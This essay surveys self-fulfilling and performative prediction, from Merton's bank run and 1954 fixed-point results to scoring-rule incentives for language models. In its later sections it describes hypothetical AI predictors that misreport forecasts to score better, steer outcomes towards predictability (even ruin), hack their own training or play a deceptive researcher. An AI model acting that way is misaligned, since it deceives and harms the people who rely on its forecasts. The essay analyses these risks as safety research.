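# Self-fulfilling predictions by language models, and what happens when such predictions are selected

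## Predictions that change what they predict

Large language models learn to predict text, and some of the text they have to predict may depend on their own output. A person can ask a model what they will say after reading its answer. A trader can ask whether a share price will rise, and if enough other traders see the answer and act on it, their trades will move the price. In both cases the prediction helps cause what it describes. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a 2022 forum post about using language models for AI safety research, raised both cases and the question of how a model settles on an answer when its choice changes which answer is right.

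How do models handle such requests in practice? Could someone select a model's outputs for their tendency to make themselves come true, or could the model start doing this itself? If the selected outputs are close to what the model would ordinarily have written, does that make them safe? These questions are recent, but sociologists and economists argued over the human version of the problem for much of the twentieth century, and most of the useful mathematics comes from them.

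### What a language model predicts

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In training, developers run it over existing text and adjust it to give more probability to the token that actually followed. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.11 if the model gave the right token 90%, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and 4.6 if it gave 1%. To write something new, the software draws a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of the whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The *base distribution*, or prior, consists of these probabilities for all possible continuations, before anyone applies extra selection.

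A prompt acts as a condition on that distribution. *Conditioning* means keeping only the cases in which something holds, without changing their relative odds. Suppose three continuations have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a condition rules out the most likely one. The odds between the other two stay at three to one, so their probabilities become 75% and 25%.

Conditioning a capable model on a prompt also conditions it on the situation the prompt implies. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* gives the example of a prompt that describes an asteroid about to hit the Earth and then introduces an excerpt from the last public broadcast before the impact. A good continuation has to fit a world in which that is happening, including how society has changed by then and how long before the strike communications fail. The post calls the situation implied by a text its *world state*,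 and describes a strong model as having a prior over world states. Text is an uneven record of the world, and the post says the two might diverge in later models, but describes this as unlikely.

Nobody inside the asteroid story reads the model's output, so the output cannot change the story's facts. In the share-price question, the output can change the facts, because the world the model has to describe includes people reading the description.

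### Reaction functions and fixed points

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, write p for the probability that a forecaster announces for an event, and f(p) for the event's actual probability after the announcement. The function f, called the *reaction function*, already averages over everything else the forecaster is unsure about, so the forecast is its only input. A forecast is a *fixed point*, or self-fulfilling, when f(p) = p, meaning that it is accurate given that the forecaster made it. Oesterheld and colleagues treat this as a standard of honesty, because a reader can conclude very little from an announced p if the true f(p) might be far from it.

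For most natural events, f is flat. Sociologist Robert K. Merton, who named the self-fulfilling prophecy in his essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), noted there that predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. If an event has a 30% chance whatever anyone predicts, then f(p) = 0.3 for every p, and the only fixed point is 30%, the ordinary correct forecast.

In Merton's parable, the Last National Bank is solvent in 1932 until a rumour of insolvency leads some depositors to withdraw their money. Their withdrawals alarm other depositors, who do the same, and the bank fails. For Merton, the prophecy has to start as "a false definition of the situation", which then prompts the behaviour that makes it true. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2009) adds the criterion that at least some of the people involved fail to see how their own belief produced the result.

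The condition f(p) = p drops both requirements, so a forecast can satisfy it without ever having been false and even when everyone understands the mechanism. A reassuring forecast that keeps depositors calm is as self-fulfilling, in this sense, as an alarming one that ruins the bank. This wider meaning matters for language models because a test of whether an output comes true would pass both forecasts.

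### A bank run with three correct forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues turn the bank run into a formula. A newspaper's AI publishes a probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers take it into account when they decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability of a run is then

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so f(p) = p at exactly those values. The newspaper can announce 10%, 60% or 90% and be right each time. No fact about the bank's books singles out one of them as the real risk, since the risk depends on which number the newspaper prints. (The formula is an illustration. Nobody fitted it to depositors, and measured human reactions may look quite different.)

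Any other announcement is wrong. If the AI publishes 50%, the true chance of a run is 47.6%. Suppose it notices this and publishes 47.6% instead. Readers relax a little further and the chance drops to 44.6%. Repeating the correction means applying f again and again, and the starting point determines where this leads:

| First forecast | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 15 rounds |
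|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.6% | 31.7% | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 65% | 66.0% | 72.1% | 82.7% | 88.7% |

The slope of f explains the pattern. Close to a fixed point, one round of correction multiplies the remaining error by roughly the slope there. At each fixed point two of the three terms in the derivative of the product vanish, which makes the slopes easy to find:

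- at 10%, 1 − 1.5(−0.5)(−0.8) = 0.4
- at 60%, 1 − 1.5(0.5)(−0.3) = 1.225
- at 90%, 1 − 1.5(0.8)(0.3) = 0.64

An announcement of 11% produces a true chance of about 10.4%, so the distance from 10% shrinks from 1 percentage point to about 0.4. An announcement of 59% produces about 58.8%, so the distance from 60% grows from 1 point to about 1.2. Repeatedly revising the forecast to match the chance it produces therefore leads to 10% from any start below 60%, and to 90% from any start above it. A forecast that starts at exactly 60% stays there.

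So this kind of revision will almost never find 60%, even though it is a perfectly accurate forecast. A direct search for solutions of f(p) = p would find it as easily as the other two. A predictor's method can thus determine which of several accurate forecasts it gives, and in this case that affects whether the bank probably survives or probably fails.

### When a correct public forecast exists

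For decades, researchers disputed whether an accurate forecast must exist when forecasts can change the outcome. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because an authoritative forecast would cause activity that changed the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the formal reply to 1954, when Herbert Simon published an analysis of election forecasts, which may create a bandwagon for the leader or sympathy for the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, made the corresponding case for prices. They distinguished private predictions, which do not influence events, from public ones, which do, and asked when a public prediction can still come true.

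A self-fulfilling forecast exists if the outcome is bounded and f is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. Simon's argument can be drawn in a square, with the forecast along the bottom, the resulting probability up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. The curve of f starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. Because the curve has no jumps, it must touch the diagonal at least once. In the bank example, it starts at 8.1%, ends at 94.6%, and crosses the diagonal three times. For forecasts over more than two outcomes, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

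A fixed point may exist without being the only one. Oesterheld and colleagues use a theorem of Banach's to show that there is exactly one if a change in the forecast always produces a smaller change in the outcome, by at least some constant factor. For example, suppose readers respond at half strength, so that f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5(p − 0.3). A first forecast of 90% leads to 60%, then 45%, then 37.5%, and on towards 30%, and every other starting point leads there too. The bank's reaction function doesn't meet the condition because its slope rises to about 1.245 in the middle. Strong reactions can give a predictor several accurate forecasts to choose between, whereas weak ones leave only one.

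The same mathematics covers self-defeating predictions, where the announcement pushes the outcome away from what was predicted. Merton called them "suicidal" prophecies and set them aside in a footnote. The standard modern example is navigation systems. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) describe a crowd leaving a concert. The system recommends the fastest road, many drivers take it, and the resulting congestion makes it slow. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintained that most self-defeating public predictions of social events still have at least one correct version in principle. For example, if announcing a forecast p makes the chance of a jam f(p) = 1 − p, a forecast of 50% is correct. But repeatedly updating a forecast of 90% never reaches 50%. It alternates between 10% and 90%, because the slope of f is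 −1 and the error never shrinks.

*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) explains self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions by the kind of people who hear them. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, and "hermits" do the opposite, as when drivers avoid a road they expect to be jammed. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast can exist even where a correct private one does not. When a substantial share of the group are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible if a correct private one is.

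The 1954 result guarantees a correct forecast only if f is continuous, and it may not be. If all drivers avoid a road when the announced chance of a jam is 50% or more, and all take it otherwise, then f jumps from 1 to 0 at 50% and no forecast is right. The same problem arises when a person asks a model what they will say next and is determined to say something else. Any single definite reply the model prints will be wrong. If it printed probabilities, and the person's behaviour shifted smoothly with them, some set of probabilities would be correct. But language models mostly print words, so the 1954 result does not guarantee that a self-fulfilling answer exists.

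Economists raised other limits. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) took up Grunberg and Modigliani's question for an economy under uncertainty. He found that even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Palacio-Vera objects that a forecaster must know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast, to compute the fixed point, so a correct forecast might exist without anyone being able to identify it.

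*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) partly answers that objection. It proves that a forecaster can efficiently learn to make accurate public predictions by publishing forecasts and observing the outcomes. The forecaster doesn't need to know how outcomes respond to forecasts, and the response can be discontinuous. However, the forecaster must be able to randomise, and "accurate" here means calibrated, so that forecasts match outcomes on average across a chosen collection of tests. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations.

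On the road with the sudden switch, a forecaster could announce a 49% chance of a jam on half the days and a 51% chance on the others. Jams would then occur on half the days, matching the average forecast of 50%. But there would be a jam on every 49% day and on none of the 51% days. The forecasts would pass any test too coarse to distinguish 49% from 51%, but most people would want more than that from a correct prediction.

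### Stable and optimal predictions

Machine learning researchers took up the subject late. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave it a general form and its current name. The paper replaces the single forecast with a whole model, and f(p) with a *distribution map*, which gives the data that will appear once someone uses the model. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the applicant more interest and so raise the risk.

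Their framework distinguishes two ways a model can be good. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that this model brings about. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest expected loss of all models when each is judged on the data it would bring about. For a single probability under a strictly proper scoring rule (one that makes the honest report the unique best report when forecasts don't influence outcomes), the stable predictions are exactly the fixed points, but optimal predictions need not be fixed points.

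Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap between stable and optimal choices with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts a chance of heads of ½ + θX, where θ is the one number it can adjust. The true chance is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the true chance. The model's loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The stable choice is θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal choice is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

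With μ and ε both at 0.2, and X at +1, the numbers are as follows:

| How the forecaster chooses | Announced chance of heads | True chance after the announcement | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The forecast with the lowest loss overstates the chance of heads by almost seven points. Exaggerating makes the coin more lopsided, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call fitting the existing coin "learning" and changing the coin "steering". Moving from the stable forecast to the optimal one adds about 0.007 to the loss through a worse fit to the existing coin but removes about 0.011 by changing the coin, so a predictor that minimises loss after deployment gives the optimal forecast.

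Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two solutions stay close when the data respond smoothly to the model and the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means that it curves upwards steeply enough around its minimum. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) stresses that they can be far apart without such conditions. In the extreme case f(p) = p, the event's probability becomes whatever the forecaster announces, so every forecast is a fixed point. Announcing 50% turns the event into a coin toss and explains none of the variation in outcomes, while announcing 0% or 100% leaves no error. Perdomo shows more generally that a calibrated predictor can have the highest expected loss of all the available options. More than one forecast can therefore be accurate, and maximising the score may favour one fixed point over another.

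A developer would also reach the two solutions differently. Repeatedly retraining a model on the data that its last version produced leads to a stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model, for much the same reason that re-forecasting settles where the slope is below one. Each round treats the current data as fixed. Finding the optimum is usually much harder, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, because it requires exploring how the world would respond to models that nobody has deployed yet. The optimum is also harder to verify, because a developer can confirm that a model is stable from that model's own data, but confirming that it is optimal requires comparing it with every alternative, each on the data that the alternative would have caused.

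## The view that filtered predictions stay about as safe as ordinary ones

Even when readers act on its forecasts, a language model might make accurate ones without ever comparing them by score. Arun Jose, who wrote *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, thought a strong model might start from what it would ordinarily write and keep only the outputs that make themselves true. He expected this to be nearly as safe as using the model without this selection.

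Jose wanted to use language models to speed up alignment research, for instance by having one simulate a superhuman researcher. Self-reference is hard to avoid in such work. A reply under Johannes Treutlein's companion post, *Training goals for large language models* (2022), pointed out that a field that uses such assistants will eventually contain text they helped to write. A model that continues the field's research then has to predict text by models like itself.

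### Likelihood and desirability

The argument first contrasts language models with optimisers, which search for whatever best achieves a goal. A standard thought experiment in AI safety is the paperclip maximiser, a machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips because its goal is to make them. A generative model, which learns a distribution and draws samples from it, has no such goal. Jose says that conditions applied to it sort outcomes "based on likelihood, not optimality". If someone asks for a lot of paperclips, the model describes a person going to a shop and buying them.

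Suppose one story in a thousand has someone buying a large quantity of paperclips, and one in a billion has a machine turning a city into paperclips. An optimiser that maximises the number of paperclips would select the machine story, but conditioning on "many paperclips" preserves the stories' relative odds, so the purchase is still a million times more likely. This protection depends on how many paperclips are requested. If the number is more than any shop could supply, the purchase no longer qualifies, and the probability shifts to the remaining stories.

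Jose applies the same reasoning to predictions that affect their own accuracy. If the model treats "this output makes itself true" as one more condition, the most likely outputs that meet it should be fairly ordinary.

### Four ways to handle self-reference

The model may do something simpler than that. If someone asks it to predict what they will say after reading its answer, it could write a plausible response based on how people in its training text respond to machines. It wouldn't check whether reading the answer would lead this person to say that, so the prediction would come true only by luck. Jose's informal tests suggested that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, behaved roughly like this.

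A more powerful model might sample from the same prior but keep only the self-fulfilling outputs. In the example of the newspaper and the bank run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% were all accurate once printed. Suppose the model would ordinarily print those figures in 20, 2 and 1 out of every 100 cases, and an inaccurate figure in the other 77:

| Forecast of a bank run | Ordinary outputs | After filtering | Fixed-point solver that picks evenly |
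|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 87.0% | 33.3% |
| 60% | 2% | 8.7% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 1% | 4.3% | 33.3% |
| Any other figure | 77% | 0% | 0% |

Filtering leaves the odds among the accurate forecasts at 20 to 2 to 1. The 90% forecast, which probably ruins the bank, becomes about four times as common but remains rare.

Jose describes fixed-point solving as an entirely different mechanism. The model works out which forecasts satisfy f(p) = p and outputs one of them, even if it would rarely have written that forecast otherwise. If it is equally likely to pick each one, it outputs 90% a third of the time. If it searches downwards from 100%, it outputs 90% every time. Jose considers fixed-point solving more dangerous because it lacks "the safety that sampling from the prior brings".

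Treutlein's post gives a more extreme case, in which a text hacks the training process so that it becomes the only training example from then on. Almost nobody would write such a text, so a model that sampled from its prior would almost never produce it. But a model might reason that earlier copies of itself make the same choices it does. If it predicts the hacking text, that is evidence that the copies did too, and so that the text already fills the training data. The prediction is then correct and earns a nearly perfect score. A filter would also let this text through, but the text's odds relative to other self-fulfilling texts would stay as tiny as they were before filtering.

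Treutlein distinguishes this kind of choice from repeated retraining on text that earlier versions of a model wrote. Such retraining can reach a fixed point, possibly a bad one, without any model reasoning about it. It may also never reach one. For example, if developers train a model to predict one more than the number it predicted last time, its predictions keep rising.

In a reply to a comment on his post, Jose said he thought the model was more likely to represent a stack of ever cruder versions of itself than to use fixed-point reasoning. To predict a share price after traders have read its answer, the model needs some idea of what that answer will be. It could get this from a cruder internal version of itself, but that version would need a still cruder one, and so on down to a version that just guesses.

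In the bank run example, each version would give the chance of a run that the forecast below it would produce, repeatedly correcting the bottom guess. A shallow stack can stop at an inaccurate forecast, while a deep one approaches 10% or 90%, depending on whether the bottom guess is below or above 60%.

If the bottom guess comes from the prior, a stack keeps some of the prior's influence, but it doesn't preserve the odds as filtering does. A deep stack can end up at 10% even if the model would almost never have printed 10% on its own. A stack could also turn into fixed-point solving because, as Treutlein notes, a capable model might work out where the recursion leads and output the end point directly.

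### A time machine that returns the simplest world

To explain selection by likelihood, Jose uses a time machine from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a work of fan fiction. Suppose the machine allows only self-consistent histories and picks the simplest, the one that takes the fewest bits of information to reach from the present world. Someone who wants a password arranges to receive a paper from their future self. They plan to send the paper back unchanged if the password on it works, and to alter it first if it doesn't. A wrong password creates a contradiction, because the paper they send differs from the one they received. The only consistent history seems to be the one in which the paper has the right password.

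In another consistent history, the paper reads "Do not mess with time", and the reader is frightened enough to send the same message back. This history may be simpler. Under this kind of prior, each extra bit needed to describe a history halves its weight, so a history that takes ten fewer bits is about a thousand times more likely.

The analogy supports Jose's view that selection tends to find something close to the present world, but it also shows that such a result can still differ from what the person wanted. The only condition they set was consistency, and they relied on their own plan to rule out any outcome other than a paper with a password on it. Similarly, someone who filters a model's outputs for self-fulfilment will get whatever ordinarily likely text passes the test, including text that passes by changing how the reader behaves.

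The comparison is inexact because the machine always returns the simplest history, whereas a language model samples and so will sometimes produce a less likely one.

### What the safety claim assumes

Jose claimed that filtered outputs should be "close to as safe as generative models are". That helps only if ordinary outputs are mostly benign, and he was unsure of this. He worried that a simulated researcher might be deceptive. It could have aims in the real world and behave well until it found evidence that people were relying on its work, then act against them. Developers could plant false evidence to test for this, but Jose thought there were too many possible signs to test one by one. A filter for self-fulfilment wouldn't remove such a character, because its predictions may come true as easily as an honest researcher's.

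He therefore suggested making the prior safer "somehow". Elsewhere in the post he mentions two ways to do this. Developers could change the training distribution, though this might make the model worse at some tasks. Or they could add conditions to the prompt, such as describing the researcher as highly sceptical that they live in a simulation. But each added condition can move the output further from the prior, and the output was supposed to be safe because it stayed close to the prior.

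The claim also holds only if self-fulfilling outputs are reasonably common. In the bank example, 23% of ordinary outputs pass the filter, so each output that passes becomes about 4.3 times as common (1/0.23). If only one output in a million passed, each would become a million times as common, and texts that the model would practically never write could dominate. This could happen when a person is determined to contradict whatever the model predicts they will say. Almost every prediction of a normal reply would fail, and the few predictions that pass may do so by confusing or frightening the person, much like the note about time.

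Jose also suggested making self-fulfilling trajectories more likely, but he didn't say how. One option is to ask about things the output barely influences. An ordinary accurate forecast is then already close to a fixed point, so a good model will often pass the test without producing unusual text. Self-fulfilling outputs would also be more common if readers believed everything they read, but this would make harmful forecasts come true as much as harmless ones.

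The relative odds of the surviving outputs also have to stay the same. *When can a mimic surprise you?*, a forum post from later in 2022, examines when they do. It uses "mimic" for a model that learns to predict data and then generates samples from its predictions. Suppose a reader mostly enjoys fantasy novels, and someone adjusts a mimic to produce only books that this reader enjoys. Most of the new books should still be fantasy. If most of them flatter the reader instead, the adjustment has changed the relative odds among the books the reader enjoys.

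The post argues that selecting for a feature of the text itself can preserve the mix of texts, but selecting for an effect on the world may not. In its example, someone trains a mimic to write books that persuade a randomly chosen person of their thesis. Few ordinary books manage this, and those that do cover many subjects. After training, nearly every book persuades its reader, but they all argue that the sky is blue.

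Whether filtered predictions stay about as safe as ordinary ones depends heavily on how they are selected. Suppose one book in 10,000 argues that the sky is blue and always persuades, while the rest persuade 5% of the time. If someone gives each book to one reader and keeps those that happened to persuade, sky-is-blue books rise from 0.01% to about 0.2% of the total. If they keep only books that would persuade almost anyone, only sky-is-blue books remain. The same distinction applies to self-fulfilling predictions, because self-fulfilment, like persuasion, is an effect on the world. Keeping predictions that happened to come true changes the mix moderately, but keeping only those that reliably come true favours texts that strongly control the outcome. It also favours trivial predictions that were going to come true anyway, unless the test excludes them.

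Finally, the model has to filter rather than search, and this is the weakest part of the argument. Jose's only reason to expect this is his impression of what GPT-3 did, and GPT-3 didn't seem to select for self-fulfilment at all. In normal use, a language model doesn't write a hundred answers and discard most of them. To produce only self-fulfilling answers in one attempt, it would need some internal way to tell which answers make themselves true, which is already much of fixed-point solving. The safety claim then depends on the model choosing among the solutions according to how likely it was to write each one, and being able to find the solutions doesn't guarantee that it will choose this way.

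A person could instead do the filtering by generating many answers and testing them, which would at least leave the model unchanged. Asking for self-fulfilling answers in the prompt is less reliable. One commenter complained that Jose's post sometimes blurred the difference between prompting a model and conditioning on a feature of its internal picture of the world, and Jose replied that he meant prompting. But a prompt saying that the next prediction will make itself true conditions only on text in which someone makes that claim, and people who make it are often wrong. Treutlein describes a similar problem with dates. If a prompt says the year is 2030, the model can't tell whether the document is really from 2030 or its writer is pretending.

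### How firmly Jose held the view

Jose wrote that filtering "doesn't seem like it would result in very dangerous behaviour", and he called self-fulfilling prophecies an unexplored problem. He thought the dangers were less likely in models that work much like those of 2022, which left open what stronger ones would do. He proposed, among other research, putting current models in self-fulfilling situations and comparing how models of different sizes and designs resolve them, partly to find out whether it is reasonable to extrapolate from current behaviour.

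One commenter doubted that training gives a model any incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions. Jose answered that even a model that only predicts the next token accurately must eventually deal with text that depends on its own output.

Another commenter was relaxed about simulated characters discovering they are in a simulation by noticing inconsistencies in their world. The commenter reasoned that a model would have to detect an inconsistency to write such a scene, and that text without the inconsistency would then be more likely. But the commenter was "currently pretty worried" about how models deal with self-fulfilling prophecies. They suggested that training on dated sequences, such as predicting tomorrow's headline from today's, might help a model learn how events follow one another in the real world.

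## The view that a predictor may steer the world towards what is easy to predict

Jose's safety claim requires a predictor to favour the outputs it would ordinarily write. A predictor could instead choose whichever output will score best for accuracy after people have reacted to it. Some outcomes are easier to forecast than others, so this rule favours forecasts that bring about the easy ones, which may not be good.

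Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) illustrates this worry with a forecasting system whose makers want accuracy but which ends up interfering with the world. If the system says that stocks will rise, they rise. The story uses George Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever, here as "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error" rather than a product of politics or spite.

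Sempere (2020), in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, classified the story's problems and looked for real cases of each type. The main example of drift towards predictability was the permanent surname, which states imposed so that officials could tax, conscript and count people. But officials, not a prediction system, made that change, and they made it to predict better. A commenter suggested the Black–Scholes formula for pricing options, saying that prices varied widely before it was published and then converged on it. Another reply cited a possibly apocryphal anecdote that prices had already roughly fitted the theory. Sempere asked readers for more examples of this drift, so the historical evidence is thin and the view rests mostly on theory.

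The story also describes the opposite incentive. In a prediction market, someone who can change an outcome can bet on an unlikely event and then make it happen. A trader profits by knowing better than the current price, and so earns a lot from a surprise that no one else expects. A lone forecaster scored on accuracy gains nothing by surprising others and does best when the outcome is nearly certain, so the push towards predictability comes from this particular kind of reward.

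*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) applies the argument to language models. It considers a *myopic* predictor, which makes each prediction as accurate as it can without regard to later ones. Such a predictor would not turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its future forecasts. But some outcomes are easier to predict than others, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that dead humans are easier to predict than living ones. The predictor could therefore still gain by giving a prediction that makes its own outcome almost inevitable, since that kind of outcome is the easiest to predict.

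A predictor that is not myopic could also try to gain by influencing which questions people ask it later, or how many. Bengio and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a good strategy for maximising long-term accuracy might involve making the world more predictable.

### Scoring the bank run

The newspaper's AI from the bank-run example makes the incentive easy to calculate. Suppose it receives the *logarithmic score*, the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened. This is the training penalty for language models with the sign reversed, so zero is perfect and larger negative numbers are worse. If the AI announces p and the true chance of a run is then f(p), its expected score is

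f(p) ln p + (1 − f(p)) ln(1 − p).

| Announced chance of a run | True chance after the announcement | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% (best on the calm side) | 8.6% | −0.301 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.325 |
| 97.3% (best overall) | 93.7% | −0.252 |

Of the three accurate forecasts, 60% scores much worse than the other two because it leaves the outcome uncertain. Those two score the same because the score measures only how predictable the outcome is, and a bank that will probably fail is as predictable as one that will probably survive.

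If the AI can also announce inaccurate figures, it scores highest by predicting a run. Announcing a 97.3% chance of failure frightens enough depositors to raise the true chance to 93.7%. Compared with announcing an honest 90%, the AI gains 0.091 because the outcome is more certain and loses 0.018 because it overstates the risk. The accuracy score therefore favours a false report that makes the bank's failure more likely.

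Announcing a likely run is the best choice because of a small asymmetry in the formula. An announcement of 0% still leaves an 8.1% risk of a run, whereas an announcement of 100% leaves a 5.4% chance of avoiding one. If the middle fixed point were at 40% instead of 60%, the best announcement would be 2.7%, and the true chance of a run would be 6.3%. The predictor has an incentive to make the outcome more certain, and a detail of how depositors react determines whether that saves or ruins the bank.

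The best announcement also depends on the scoring rule. If the AI's penalty were the squared difference between forecast and outcome, it would do best to announce 100%, even though the true chance would then be 94.6%. The log score rules this out because a forecaster who announces 100% and is wrong scores minus infinity.

### Why the best report is rarely honest

The same pull exists under every strictly proper scoring rule. When a forecaster honestly reports a true chance q, the expected score is a function G(q), which strict propriety requires to be strictly convex, or curved upwards like a bowl. For the log score, G is lowest at 50% and highest at 0% and 100%. A developer can't remove the reward for extreme probabilities by flattening G, because the same curvature gives honest reports the best expected score when forecasts have no influence.

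*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld, 2022) shows that if a scoring rule treats two possible outcomes symmetrically, the more confident fixed point always scores better. An asymmetric rule may favour a fixed point that makes one particular outcome likely, even if that leaves more uncertainty.

They explain the dishonesty with a betting market. Suppose a trader can buy contracts that pay $1 if a candidate wins. If the trader buys at every price up to 60 cents and no higher, an observer can infer that the trader gives the candidate a 60% chance. But the trader now has a stake in the result. If buying more at 61 cents would make a win more likely, the trader may still profit, because the contracts they already hold become more valuable. The final price is then higher than the trader's actual estimate of the candidate's chances.

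The size of the distortion follows from setting the derivative of the expected score to zero. At any best report strictly between 0 and 1,

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p),

where g is the slope of G. The left side is the error in the report. On the right, f′(p) measures how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast, and g/g′ compares the reward for a more extreme outcome with the penalty for misreporting. For the log score, g/g′ is p(1 − p) ln(p/(1 − p)). At 97.3% in the bank example, the two factors are about 0.38 and 0.094, and their product is the 3.6-point gap between the announced and true chances.

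An honest report can therefore be optimal only where the outcome doesn't respond to small changes in the forecast or where the bowl is flat. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a smooth reaction function drawn at random from a suitably broad family, with probability 1 no optimal report strictly between 0 and 1 is a fixed point.

Even with only one fixed point, a predictor can score better by giving an inaccurate forecast that changes the outcome. In the earlier example where readers respond at half strength, f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5(p − 0.3), and 30% is the only accurate forecast. Announcing 10% instead lowers the true chance to 20% and raises the expected log score from −0.611 to −0.545. If a developer made sure that the only self-fulfilling forecast was harmless, the predictor in this example would still score best by reporting about half the true chance.

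Oesterheld and colleagues also bound the error. If the slope of f never exceeds L, a best report is off by at most about 0.22L under the log score and at most 0.5L under the quadratic score, which is based on squared errors. In simulations with straight-line reaction functions, the worst cases reached these bounds for slopes up to one half. At a slope of one quarter, log-score reports were off by up to about 5 percentage points. Errors are therefore small when a prediction has little influence on the outcome, though an error of 5 points is large if the true chance is 2%.

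With two outcomes, a developer can make the error as small as they like by choosing an unusual scoring rule, for which g(p) = e^(Kp) with a large K, but the stakes then become very uneven. Keeping reports within 1 point of the truth for slopes up to 1 requires a K of 100, which penalizes a given misreport near 67% about 17 million times as heavily as the same misreport near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. A model trained on such a rule might predict well in part of the range and badly elsewhere.

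The exponential rule also gives higher scores for higher values of p, so it favours whichever fixed point makes the event most likely. It favours a bank run if the developer asks for the chance of a run, and survival if the developer asks for the chance that the bank survives. Developers could use this to choose good outcomes, but Hubinger and colleagues object that anyone who specifies desirable outcomes and rewards predictions for producing them is in effect building an agent, and has given up the reason for using a predictor.

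With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for all reaction functions of a given strength. When influence is weak, the smallest error that a rule can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to that influence. The proof relies on the additional ways a forecaster can misreport when there are more than two outcomes. It identifies a shift of probability among outcomes that the scoring rule penalizes only slightly, then constructs a world that becomes easier to predict when the forecaster makes that shift. The case of three or more outcomes matters more for language models, which spread their probability over thousands of possible tokens.

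Oesterheld and colleagues estimated typical errors by generating 1,000 random linear reaction functions over five outcomes and finding the best report for each under the quadratic score. They abandoned 52 runs that took too long. The average distance between the report and the true probabilities was 0.10, about the same as wrongly moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another, and in a quarter of the cases it was above 0.138. Errors tended to be larger when the honest forecast was far from an even spread, and the location of the honest forecast predicted the error somewhat better than the strength of the influence did. The results show that sizeable errors are common in the model, but the reaction functions were random, and real audiences could react more weakly.

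### Would people refuse a bad prediction?

People might prevent the worst of this by acting on forecasts of catastrophe. If they avert the catastrophe, the forecast will be wrong, so a predictor that seeks accuracy will avoid giving it. Something similar may have happened in the 2014 Ebola epidemic. Sempere quotes an account of a forecast of up to 1.4 million cases by early 2015 that assumed no further intervention. The forecast proved far too high, but according to that account it helped trigger the international response that averted the worst.

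Hubinger and colleagues consider this reply and think it moves the problem to other futures. A catastrophe that people recognise and can prevent is no longer a fixed point. The remaining candidates are predictable futures that look good to readers, and futures that readers dislike but bring about anyway.

A predictor that searches through many futures that look good for the most predictable one could choose a bad one, even if many of them are presumably good, because readers' approval removes only the bad futures they can recognise. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that people are good at judging the distant future, which is likely to be complex, confusing and unlike anything familiar. This part of the argument is much weaker for a forecast about next week, when people know what they want and will soon see whether they got it.

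Their other point applies even to short forecasts with obvious consequences. If a trusted model predicts that a share price will fall, shareholders as a group would do better to ignore it, but each one does better to sell before the others do. Depositors in the bank example are in the same position, so the 97.3% announcement can cause the bank to fail even if nobody wants it to. Preventing the predicted outcome takes coordination of the kind the Ebola response had, which a crowd of anxious depositors lacks.

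*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) offers some evidence on how people adapt to an AI's predictions. In its experiment, 201 participants faced the same choice in five consecutive rounds, and after each round they saw the AI's prediction, their own choice and the result. They could take one box or two, as in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which one box holds a large prize only if a predictor expected the player to take that box alone. When the AI predicted two boxes every time, participants took both boxes more often as the rounds went on, and its accuracy rose significantly. When it always predicted one box, its accuracy stayed roughly stable.

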